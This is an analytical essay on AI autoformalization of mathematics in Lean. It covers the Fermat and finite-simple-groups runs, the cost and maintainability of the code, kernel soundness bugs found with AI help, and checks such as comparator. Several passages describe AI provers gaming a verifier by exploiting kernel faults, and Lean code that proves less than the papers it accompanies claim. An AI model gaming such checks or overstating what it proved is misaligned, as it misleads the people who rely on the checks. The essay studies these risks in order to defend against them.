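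By autumn, mathematicians were doing similar work on monthly subscriptions. Scott Armstrong, of CNRS and Sorbonne University, formalized a 145-page paper he had written with Vlad Vicol in about 36 hours, and the result has 270,000 lines. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) recommends a $200 subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, ideally both. A strong model directs the work, a very cheap one writes most of the code and gets about 80% of it right, and better models repair the rest. He has several subscriptions, and he uses a server with many processors because up to a dozen agents may be running Lean at once. He had also been formalizing since the spring, so a beginner should expect to be slower.

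Formalizing a paper doesn't seem to take much knowledge of its subject. The computer scientist Dmitriy Traytel had Claude formalize his cousin's paper on financial mathematics in Isabelle while he was on holiday, as a surprise for the cousin. In Traytel (2026), *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, he calls himself "quite clueless" about the field. He mostly just encouraged Claude to keep going, and after three weeks he had a finished proof of over 100,000 lines. But he had picked a paper with a short proof, and he kept reaching the limits of his subscription and then had to continue with a weaker model.

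*A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, published in November) gives a basic set of prompts for any paper under 150 pages that is self-contained apart from what Mathlib supplies. The student's paper is short enough, but it relies on three theorems that Mathlib lacks, which matters more than its length. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading models on 341 formalization tasks from 24 advanced sources and found that success depended less on the branch of mathematics than on whether a model could build the missing definitions and lemmas. The whole job might take a week if the student's three theorems are close to what Mathlib has, but if one of them depends on a long chain of unformalized papers, the project could be many times the size of the paper. The student would have trouble telling in advance which case applied.

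Formalizing a paper also takes some of the author's time, even with a subscription. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a program that formalizes an author's own paper. It asks the author whenever a statement has more than one reading, and leaves to the author any repair that might change the paper's claims. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) offers a similar system to economists and computer scientists who do not know Lean. It has handled 20 complete papers and includes a dashboard for reviewing the formal statements.

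### The Fermat run

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. It was the last entry without a formal proof on Freek Wiedijk's *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, a long-running list that tracks the progress of proof assistants. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long but depends on much earlier mathematics. In outline, a solution to the equation would give rise to a particular curve. Wiles showed that such curves are modular, meaning they correspond to certain highly symmetric functions. An earlier theorem of Kenneth Ribet implies that this curve can't be modular, so no solution exists.

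Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also leads a group at Columbia University, wanted to see how far the company's model Claude could get with a formal version. The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They had also been duplicating one another's work, according to DAPLab, the Columbia laboratory whose members built the platform Peng used next. About 7% of the finished code, excluding automatically generated text, comes from these attempts.

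The platform, Prove2Me, divides a proof into cards. Each card has one theorem statement, a description in ordinary language and links to the statements its proof uses. An agent can prove a card assuming the linked statements hold, while other agents prove those. No agent has to keep the whole argument in memory, and dozens can work at once. The descriptions let agents search for results that others have already proved. Prove2Me also stores statements and proofs in separate files, so Lean has less to recheck after each change.

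This arrangement wastes effort if a statement is false, because agents may build on it for days before anyone finds out. Other agents therefore usually checked each statement before work on it began. On the last day, one reviewing agent approved a false lemma, and a second found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. Agents also badly overestimated how long steps would take. On the fifth morning they allowed one to three weeks in their shared plan for the rest of an argument by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening.

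The run to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem began on 7 August 2026 and ended on the night of 17 August. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and suggested priorities, but contributed no mathematics during the run. The agents did, however, follow a published exposition of Wiles's proof, build on Mathlib and adapt 106 files from two projects by human formalizers, one led by Kevin Buzzard.

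Anthropic says the Fermat run used about six billion output tokens, the units of text that a model writes and AI companies charge for, but gives no price. The textbook project allows a guess. Its 561 million output tokens made up about $14,000 of its $100,000 bill, because agents read far more than they write. At the same rates and proportions, the Fermat run would have cost about $150,000 for output and something like $1 million in total. Anthropic used an internal model, so the real figure could be quite different.

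That happens to be about the size of Buzzard's five-year grant for formalizing the theorem, which *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) puts at about £934,000. But the grant pays for different work, since Buzzard's project will at first assume results known by the 1980s, and its members write general code for other people to use. Smaller theorems cost far less. Anthropic researchers formalized Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days on three personal subscriptions.

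Two months later, Axiom Math finished a larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists all the groups from which one can build every finite group, and about 100 mathematicians proved it in some 15,000 pages of articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days. They found 34 places where the published argument needed a noteworthy change, besides many misprints. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, twice as many as for the formalization of the odd order theorem, which is one early step in the classification.

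| Work | How and when | Source pages | Lines of code | Lines per page | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd order theorem | by hand, 2013 | 255 | 150,000 | 590 | six years |
| Bernstein's paper, in Lean | by hand, 2023 | 5.5 | 3,632 | 660 | 15 days |
| Gloeckle and colleagues' textbook | AI, March 2026 | 500 | 130,000 | 260 | one week |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | AI, August 2026 | 129, plus earlier work | 13 million | – | 11 days |
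| Armstrong's paper with Vicol | AI, September 2026 | 145 | 270,000 | 1,860 | 36 hours |
| Classification of finite simple groups | AI, October 2026 | 15,000 | 43.1 million | 2,870 | 24 days |

### Kontorovich's inequality

These projects might mean that formal mathematics has begun to catch up with ordinary mathematics. A year earlier that looked unlikely. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, assumed that new mathematics and formal libraries both grow exponentially, and judged that new mathematics grows faster. If that continued, formalization would never catch up. He could not state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, let alone prove them. He proposed having AI agents translate the existing literature, with a mathematician stepping in to help.

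He gave the inequality as an impression, without measured rates, so the rates used here are only illustrative. Suppose formal libraries cover 1% of mathematics, the literature grows by 5% a year and the libraries by 3%. After 20 years the libraries cover 1% × (1.03/1.05)²⁰, or 0.68%. Even if the inequality is reversed and the libraries grow by 10% a year, full coverage takes 99 years. If they double every year, it takes about seven.

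Kontorovich's inequality may not have held for percentage growth even in 2025. Mathlib has about 2.2 million lines, and if it gains 300,000 a year it is growing by about 14%, probably faster than the literature. But Gloeckle and colleagues observe that its growth has become roughly linear, which means its percentage growth shrinks each year. At 300,000 lines a year, that rate would fall below 5% in about 13 years.

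The absolute amounts support his pessimism better. At the textbook project's rate of 260 lines a page, 300,000 lines cover about 1,150 pages, or fewer than 60 papers of 20 pages each. ArXiv's mathematics listings were growing by nearly 6,000 entries a month in 2026.

AI projects then produced proofs of Fermat's theorem, the classification and the Riemann hypothesis, which together with Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* come to about 89 million lines, some 40 times the size of Mathlib. All of them date from August to November. The Stacks Project is an online reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry, a field where a single modern proof may use results that Mathlib did not have. Measured in lines, ε is now far above δ. The change is smaller in pages, because the classification and the Stacks Project together are about as long as 1,100 ordinary papers, less than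 a week of new arXiv entries.

If authors formalized their own papers, as Armstrong now does, formal mathematics would keep pace with new work without any central effort, and only the backlog would remain. Gloeckle and colleagues think that 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks would cover the definitions and tools that most modern research needs. At their price, formalizing these books would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, or much less if they achieve the savings they hope for. Axiom alone raised $200 million in March 2026, so money is probably not the obstacle. But 89 million lines count towards Kontorovich's ε only if other mathematicians can build on them.

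### Code that compiles and code that others can use

Kontorovich describes a 140-line Lean proof that √2 is irrational, written with the help of an AI system. Mathlib already has the theorem as `irrational_sqrt_two`, so one citation would have been enough. Both versions are valid, but a library full of such needlessly long proofs soon becomes impossible to search or change.

In *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, Testa (2026) explains that Mathlib's contributors aim for short lemmas that each do one thing, so that people writing later proofs can find the ones they need. He says choosing these lemmas is still more of an art than an automated process. AI systems tend to follow the order of a textbook argument and accumulate intermediate facts until the conclusion follows.

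Anthropic asked Claude what would keep the Fermat proof out of Mathlib, and published the answers. About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another file. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Over 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, compared with two files in Mathlib itself. The agents proved the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and others only in the special cases that Fermat's theorem needs, whereas Mathlib is meant to contain each theorem once, in general form. Mathlib also requires contributors to understand everything an AI system has written for them, and nobody has read all 13 million lines of the proof.

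*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues, 2026) reports that the sphere-packing team tried to clean up the code that Math Inc's system had produced from 40 pages of research articles, but found it less trouble to start again, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues expect the Fermat code to have little lasting value, although Buzzard had told Anthropic that such code was now robust enough to build on. Perhaps the Fermat code is solid enough to support more theorems, but too narrow and repetitive for people to want it. Avigad and colleagues also call a lousy formalization of known results worse than none, since it could discourage anyone from doing the job properly. The sphere-packing project is some evidence against that fear, because the original team carried on.

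A journal could accept a file that compiles with one stated version of Lean, without requiring code of Mathlib's quality. Liehr and colleagues describe this kind of one-off check. But it would create more work later. If 50 authors needed the three theorems missing from the student's paper, all 50 might formalize them separately, much as the Fermat agents restated one lemma in 300 files. Blanchet's program lets authors share their code to avoid this, but someone then has to keep the shared code working. When Anthropic moved the Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26% of the proof files changed, and 5,672 files needed individual repair.

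For Mathlib, volunteers do much of that work. In mid-2026 its contribution page listed more than 2,600 proposed changes awaiting a decision, about 93 for each of the 28 people who can accept them. Donors pay for some of the rest. De Moura (2026) reports in *The State of Lean* that Alex Gerko gave $10 million in July 2025, half to an initiative supporting Mathlib and half to improving Lean's user interface, and that the Simons and Sloan foundations also contribute. Axiom, an investor-backed company, built the Stacks library for reuse and would have to maintain its 16 million lines itself or find somebody who will. De Moura promised that 2026 would be the last year of significant changes to Lean, which would reduce upkeep for everybody. But a requirement that added thousands of files a year would need paid maintainers, and no one who favours a requirement has said where the money would come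 from.

### How many people use a proof assistant

Nobody has counted the users of proof assistants. Farmer (2026), in *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility*, estimates that there are fewer than 300,000 among more than 30 million mathematics practitioners, which is at most 1% "and probably far less". His practitioners include engineers, scientists and computing professionals, so the share among research mathematicians could be quite different. De Moura counted more than 90,000 installations of the Lean extension for VS Code between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025. Over 17,000 of them were in the last three months, 21% more than in the previous quarter. Many of the people who installed it must be students or programmers, and some will have tried Lean once and given up.

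The arXiv disclosures that Jin and colleagues analysed give a better indication for mathematicians, with 1.3% of papers reporting AI help with formalization or verification. The figure excludes anyone who formalized by hand or disclosed nothing, and it predates most of the autumn's progress. Lean code was far more common among OpenAI's October manuscripts.

Farmer blames the low uptake of proof assistants on the systems themselves. They are designed more for certifying results than for communicating them, they use unfamiliar logics, and they take so long to learn that users seldom learn a second. He would rather have mathematicians write definitions and statements in a formal language and prove the statements in the ordinary way. AI systems weaken his argument about learning, since Traytel's and Armstrong's prompts contain almost no Lean. But mathematicians still need to be able to read Lean,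 and Liehr and colleagues teach their readers to read Lean statements before explaining how to have an AI system write the proofs. A journal that required checked proofs from everyone would have to expect at least that much of its authors, almost none of whom have used Lean.

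## Whether the checking software can be trusted

Almost no authors subject to such a rule could inspect the program that checked their proofs, but all of them would depend on it. A single soundness bug, which lets a proof assistant accept a proof of something false, can make its results worthless, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Someone who can get Lean to accept 0 = 1 can also get it to accept the Riemann hypothesis or its negation. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), the report of a large collaboration that used Lean, described such bugs as "rare but not entirely non-existent". The following summer, people found several a month in Lean alone.

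### What runs when Lean accepts a proof

Suppose a journal receives the doctoral student's paper with a Lean file, and an editor checks the file with Lean, which accepts the theorem. The editor is relying on several things besides the kernel.

Lean's logic is the least worrying part of the system. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates set theory into a logic like Lean's, and a version of that logic back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), Mario Carneiro has proved that Lean's own logic is consistent if a set theory of this kind is.

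The kernel is more likely to be wrong, because it is a C++ program and programmers make mistakes. It also depends on a compiler, on code that manages the computer's memory, and on a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Since September 2026 Lean's developers have required a recent version of that library because bugs in older versions could, in rare cases, make Lean accept wrong results, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). A faulty processor could also produce a wrong verdict, but the editor can guard against that by running the check on another computer.

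The student's file is a program. Lean users can write their own tactics, and Lean runs these alongside the kernel on the editor's computer. The kernel catches a buggy tactic's mistakes, but someone could write a tactic that adds a theorem to the accepted results without sending it to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that a determined attacker's code can compromise the whole computer, after which no check run on it can be trusted.

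The manual therefore distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. An AI system rewarded for whatever Lean accepts may find a fault in Lean before it finds a proof, without intending to deceive anyone. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that a small model's apparent successes relied on a known fault in an old version of Lean. The researchers had Lean list the axioms behind each proof and discarded four solutions at one search budget and eight at another. They found no such proofs from two other models.

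Most authors would probably use AI to meet a requirement, so a journal would have to treat almost every file as possibly malicious, including the student's.

### The faults found in 2026

AI systems have also become good at finding these faults on purpose. In March 2026 a researcher guiding an AI model found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq. Rocq allows a function to call itself only if the calls eventually stop. Without that rule, one could define a number as itself plus one, which is a contradiction. The vulnerability database VulnCheck describes several Rocq faults, including two that let a definition past the rule. It credits one to Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard, and the other had been there since version 8.20. Version 9.2.0 fixed both. A different fault had no fix when OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* recorded it in August.

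The Lean Language Reference's release notes, from *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) to version 4.34.0, list at least eight soundness bugs fixed between 22 July and 14 September. In the table, nanoda is a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently of Lean's kernel, and comparator is a tool for judging proofs that may be dishonest.

| Lean release | Soundness bugs | Who found them | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
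| 4.32.1, 22 July | 1 | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | none on comparator |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | 1 | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | comparator affected; an old nanoda accepted the false proof |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | 3, possibly 4 | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with a cybersecurity AI | one affected comparator; nanoda caught them all |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | 3 | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | nanoda accepted the false proof from one |

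The July bug that Kumar found became famous because it seemed to settle the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean, which both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted.

Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a fault in the kernel, reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report (de Moura, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, 2026) and released it the same day (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026).

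The fault was that the kernel did not check one part of the definition when a type was defined in terms of collections of itself, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. Lean's elaborator does check that part, so the fault could be triggered only by a program that sent a bad definition straight to the kernel. The other seven bugs in the table also required deliberately constructed inputs. Theorems formalized in the usual way were therefore not in doubt, but anyone who relied on the kernel to check files from strangers was at risk.

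On 2 August, Brossard (2026) warned a security mailing list in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that existing proofs should be rechecked. He wrote that no stable release contained the fix, although one had come out five days earlier. He also noted that the Lean project had no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities. For three days, anybody could have copied the working exploit from Kumar's public files.

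In September the security company Trail of Bits showed that Lean could also go wrong even when the kernel had no fault. The company's *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* includes a screenshot of the editor displaying check marks beside an absurdly short proof of the theorem. To save time, Lean can run a long calculation as compiled code and accept the result without checking it. For one extreme input to a text-handling function, the compiled code gave an answer that contradicted the function's definition in Lean. The company's staff found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to try out a method of code review.

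The flaw affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The Lean team merged a fix for the most serious part within about three hours of the report and for the rest within five days. Unlike the Collatz fault, this one left a trace, because Lean lists an extra axiom for each calculation it accepts without checking. Anyone who asked for the list would have seen the extra axiom, but a reader who looked only at the check marks would have been misled.

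### Comparing systems

Lawrence Paulson, the Cambridge computer scientist who created Isabelle, recommends HOL Light or its relative HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness (Paulson 2026, *Why is it all in the kernel?*). He says Isabelle has had more soundness bugs than those two, but still few, and far fewer than "certain other systems". These presumably include Rocq (formerly Coq), whose own list of critical bugs since version 8.0 runs to about 800 lines.

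His ranking is plausible, but these tallies are a poor guide to how many bugs remain, because the number found depends on how hard people look. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, in its whole release history. The eight in Lean 4 were found in under eight weeks, most of them after OpenAI had set its models to look for such bugs. If somebody searched Isabelle as thoroughly, its total would probably rise too. A project that publishes every fault, as Rocq's developers do, also looks worse than one that keeps no list.

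Some soundness bugs are more dangerous than others. An honest user could in principle stumble on the Rocq bug credited to Stérin and Brossard, because it works in plain definitions, without tactics or added code. Lean's eight bugs all took deliberate effort to trigger. For the doctoral student, who is not trying to cheat, that difference matters more than the total number of bugs.

### Guarding against a faulty kernel

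Paulson explains the ranking by what each kernel contains. Lean and Rocq have rules for recursive types or functions built into their kernels. The kernels of the HOL systems and Isabelle contain only a few basic rules of logic, and their developers construct everything else from these. If they make a mistake in doing so, the kernel rejects it. Paulson compares the work to breaking rocks, but it keeps the risky part outside the kernel. The Collatz fault and a number of Rocq's bugs were in that part. A smaller kernel would not have prevented every fault in the table, though, since one was in the code that manages memory.

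Lean's developers are working on simpler kernels, but they have put more effort into proving that a kernel is correct. In October they released con-leche, which *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the program and its proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts is true in a model built from set theory, which rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz case. The argument is a little circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The compiler could still introduce an error, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

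This kind of work also finds bugs. Carneiro is trying to prove that lean4lean, another Lean kernel written in Lean, is correct, and the paper *Lean4Lean* mentions a soundness bug found as a result.

The other defence is to run several checkers on the same proof. Lean can export a proof object as plain data that any of them can read. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison, lists about three dozen checkers, including programs in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. It tests them on 97 invalid proofs, and the current official kernel rejects all 97. That is reassuring about known ways to fool a checker, but it is little evidence that the kernel would reject an invalid proof that used a new one.

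Paulson is sceptical of this defence. Before Collatz, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and nanoda missed the Collatz error too. He compares this to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. He was too pessimistic. Within days, Selsam's first group of bugs turned up in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

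The Collatz case shows how two checkers can fail together. Lean's kernel ignored part of the definition, so the proof could contain anything there. Nanoda checked that part and would normally have rejected the nonsense in it, but the proof included an expression that exploited an unrelated fault in nanoda. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's fault, and it had been repaired a week before Gopinathan reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

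Two checkers can also share a mistake. One of the September faults got past nanoda because nanoda and the official kernel skipped the same test. Lean4lean had the Collatz fault because its author closely followed the official kernel in that part.

Suppose, for illustration, that an honest mistake gets past each of two checkers once in a million proofs. If their faults are unrelated, it gets past both about once in a trillion. But an attacker, or an AI system that tries thousands of approaches, does not submit proofs at random, so the risk depends on whether both checkers have a usable fault on the same day. If each has one on a tenth of all days, and the faults are again unrelated, both do on about four days a year. The attacker must still find a way to combine the faults, but the two checkers give much less protection than the one-in-a-trillion figure suggests.

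### Comparator

Comparator protects against the rest of what a dishonest file can do. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes its steps, which an editor could use on the student's paper as follows:

1. Somebody the editor trusts writes a challenge file containing the formal statement of the theorem, without a proof.
2. The student submits a solution file with the same theorem and a proof.
3. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, so that any program hidden in the file cannot interfere with the check.
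4. It exports the finished proof as plain data, which cannot run anything.
5. Outside the sandbox, it compares the two statements and every definition they depend on. A student who had quietly redefined "prime" would fail here.
6. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones.
7. It sends the proof through Lean's kernel and, if the editor asks, through other checkers.

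The editor still has to trust comparator, the sandbox and whoever wrote the challenge file, and hope that no fault affects all the checkers at once. The other checkers matter because comparator's final step is only as reliable as the kernels it uses. In July, comparator used nanoda only if someone switched it on, so a user who relied on Lean's own kernel alone would have accepted the Collatz proof. The current manual recommends using several kernels whenever a proof may be malicious.

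But people don't always run these checks. Kevin Buzzard points out on Xena that by mid-November nobody had systematically applied the recommended tests to the Lean code that came with OpenAI's October manuscripts. De Moura says that the current method of running external checkers does not scale to very large developments, such as one project of more than 50 million lines and proposed libraries of over a billion. External checking is therefore hardest for AI-generated proofs that are too long for anybody to read.

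### Kernels and referees

Nobody has measured how often referees pass false theorems, so an exact comparison with Lean is impossible. But referees and kernels tend to fail in different ways. Referees miss honest mistakes, such as the wrong lemma that Voevodsky's readers overlooked for six years. None of the eight Lean bugs would have let that lemma through in an ordinary file. For an author who is trying to be correct, even the faulty July 2026 kernel was a far more reliable check than a referee.

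The Collatz error lasted only three days, but a false lemma in an obscure paper could last longer, because it would not attract the experts who investigate a disproof of a famous conjecture. However, unlike thirty years of refereeing, old Lean proofs can be rerun, and if somebody reruns them on a repaired kernel, it can find the false lemma without any expert's interest.

Referees do have one advantage in that they make mistakes independently. A careless referee may harm one or two papers, whereas a kernel fault affects every journal that uses the kernel, and anyone who learns of it can exploit it repeatedly until the developers fix it. Requiring everyone to use Lean would replace many small, scattered errors with rare ones that could affect the whole literature at once.

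### The day the kernel fails

Any compulsory system would have to plan for the discovery of such bugs. After the Collatz case, de Moura commented that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are so good at exploiting them. No journal requires Lean, so none has had to decide what it would do when a bug is found.

If every journal had required a Lean proof in July 2026, editors could not have relied on Lean's kernel alone for new papers once the fault became public. They could have paused for a few days or used an up-to-date independent checker in the meantime. This would have been a nuisance, but no worse than many delays authors already face.

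Rechecking the papers they had already accepted would have been a bigger job, but it would have taken surprisingly little computing time. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, the official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib. Suppose journals accept 6,000 papers a month, each 20 pages long, and formalizing a page takes 1,860 lines, as in Scott Armstrong's AI-written formalization. A year's papers would come to about 2.7 billion lines, more than 1,000 times the length of Mathlib. If each line took as long to check as a line of Mathlib, checking them all would take about 600 hours of processor time, or roughly a day on a machine with 25 processors. This assumes that the journals had kept the exported proofs. If they had kept only the Lean source, they might have had to adapt it to a new version of Lean first, as Anthropic did with its proof of Fermat's Last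 Theorem.

A person would need to examine any paper that failed the second check, because a theorem might still be true even if its proof exploits a fault in the checker. The author might not have known what the AI system had done, and would need time to repair the proof. Meanwhile, other authors would have cited the result and built on it.

Repairs also take time to reach users. According to Red Hat Bugzilla, Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, did not get an update for one of the Rocq faults fixed in version 9.2.0 until 3 October 2026. While a fault remains unrepaired, a journal needs another checker. VulnCheck describes an unrepaired weakness in Rocq that Rocq's built-in audit misses but its separate checker, coqchk, catches. A sensible rule would therefore require at least two checkers from the start, stored proofs, and someone assigned to rerun them.

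The doctoral student would be fairly safe on such a day, because a referee could still read the 60 pages. If a theorem's only proof was a file of millions of lines that nobody had read, mathematicians would have to wait for the repaired software to recheck it, or for a shorter proof that people could follow.

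## Whether people can tell what has been proved

Even a faultless kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to check that this statement matches the theorem in the paper. For the doctoral student's paper, this might take a referee ten minutes or several weeks, depending mostly on how many of the definitions are already in Mathlib.

### Statements that look right

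Kevin Buzzard gives an example on Xena of how a formal statement can go wrong. With the variables renamed, it is:

```lean
import Mathlib

def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

The word `Prop` marks this as a statement, ∀ means "for all", and ℕ stands for the natural numbers. The statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean accepts the definition, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A correct version also assumes that x, y and z are greater than 0.

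Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous than those that make it false, which soon come to light, as with Euler's formula. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (Naskręcki, 2026) gives the example of a theorem meant to say that every prime above 2 is odd. The Lean version assumes that p is prime and that p = 4, and concludes that p is odd. No prime equals 4, so the theorem applies to no numbers, and the kernel accepts a one-line proof of it. The contradiction is easy to spot here, but in a research paper it might be spread over a dozen technical hypotheses. Tao considers such errors a particular risk when an AI system has written both the statement and the proof.

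Mathlib's conventions can also mislead a reader. Its functions always return a value, even where mathematicians would call the result undefined. For example, it defines both the logarithm of 0 and the least element of an empty set of natural numbers to be 0. Lean's kernel can therefore accept a theorem about "the least number with property P" even if no number has property P.

### Buzzard's audit

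Buzzard's post, from November 2026, is about what readers can conclude when somebody announces that Lean has checked a proof. He wants them to ask four questions, especially if an AI system wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a fault in the kernel?

Software such as comparator and independent checkers can do most of the work of answering the last three questions, but only a person can settle the question about the statement.

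Buzzard counted 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on Mastodon, believes the Lean code also leaves out the main theorem of OpenAI's document on the homotopy hypothesis, which concerns the same kind of objects as Voevodsky's false theorem of 1989.

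OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were finished and included whatever code it had. But a reader who knew only that a manuscript "came with Lean code" would be misled in about one case in eight.

A Lean expert can usually judge a statement quickly if it uses only Mathlib's definitions, but some statements need thousands of lines of new definitions. Someone has proposed adding the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations, to Google DeepMind's public collection of open problems stated in Lean. The proposed statement relies on more than 10,000 lines that are not in Mathlib. Axiom's theorem classifying the finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, mostly because Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups, the exceptional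 ones that belong to no infinite family. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully.

He considers the proof in Axiom's code by far the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly. This is good evidence because if a faulty definition had replaced a real sporadic group with something else, the list would be incomplete, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But the argument works only for errors that make the theorem harder to prove. If the theorem is only that every finite simple group is on the list, a definition that let too many groups onto the list would make it easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal the error.

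*Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using proof assistants to oversee AI, is more optimistic about the reader's task. It argues that checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof, and cites Fermat's Last Theorem, where a person has to verify one short claim and the kernel checks hundreds of pages. This is right for Fermat and, to a lesser extent, for the classification, where Axiom's definitions would fill about 112 pages at 50 lines to a page, against 15,000 pages of published proof.

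Formalization might not reduce a referee's reading for an ordinary paper. If the doctoral student's theorem needed as many new definitions as the Hodge conjecture, a referee would have to read 200 pages of Lean instead of 60 pages of mathematics. A universal rule would therefore help referees least in fields with poor Mathlib coverage.

Mismatches also occur where the mathematics is simple. *The Footprint Moved*, from Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI agents, applies Buzzard's four questions to 26 Lean files that the site's own pages cite. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files prove, and the agents listed twenty further discrepancies for later. In most of those twenty, the file proved something exact about its own definition, while the page described what the definition stood for. The site's audience is presumably small,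 but a company could make the same mistake in a press release.

### Whether Lean checked the written argument

A paper can state its theorem correctly in Lean and still contain a wrong written proof. Lean's kernel can confirm that the theorem is proved, but not that the written argument is the proof it checked. Readers of a paper that comes with Lean code can easily assume that it has confirmed both.

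A Lean proof can compile even when the informal proof it was meant to translate is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. Then p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a bad proof, which factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At x = 0 the bad factorization gives −1, whereas p(0) = 1. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, and the proof compiled. Somebody who saw only the bad proof and the news that the Lean version had compiled would think that Lean had confirmed the bad proof.

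They then examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean formalization. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct. They take no position on whether the written proof is right, but found two places where the code proves something different from the written proof.

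One is an estimate for a function F on a square whose opposite edges are joined. An operator N differentiates F in a fixed direction, and the lemma concerns its inverse, N⁻¹. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F using m + 4 derivatives of F, and the Lean code uses m + 5. To see where the numbers come from, break F into waves, each with a frequency k:

- Applying N⁻¹ can multiply a wave by about |k|.
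- Taking m derivatives multiplies it by about |k|ᵐ.
- If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave's original size is at most about |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾.

The product is |k|⁻³, and the sum of |k|⁻³ over all frequencies in two dimensions is finite, which gives the bound. This arithmetic supports the paper's estimate, which is stronger than the Lean version because it assumes one fewer derivative. The Lean proof sums |k|⁻⁴ instead, and its extra assumption does no harm there because F has derivatives of every order.

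The other mismatch is more substantial. To prove that two solutions must coincide, the paper cites a published theorem to bound the effect of pressure near the edge of a large ball. The Lean proof replaces that theorem with a different inequality and gets a different bound, which also depends on how sharply the velocity varies. Neither bound can easily replace the other.

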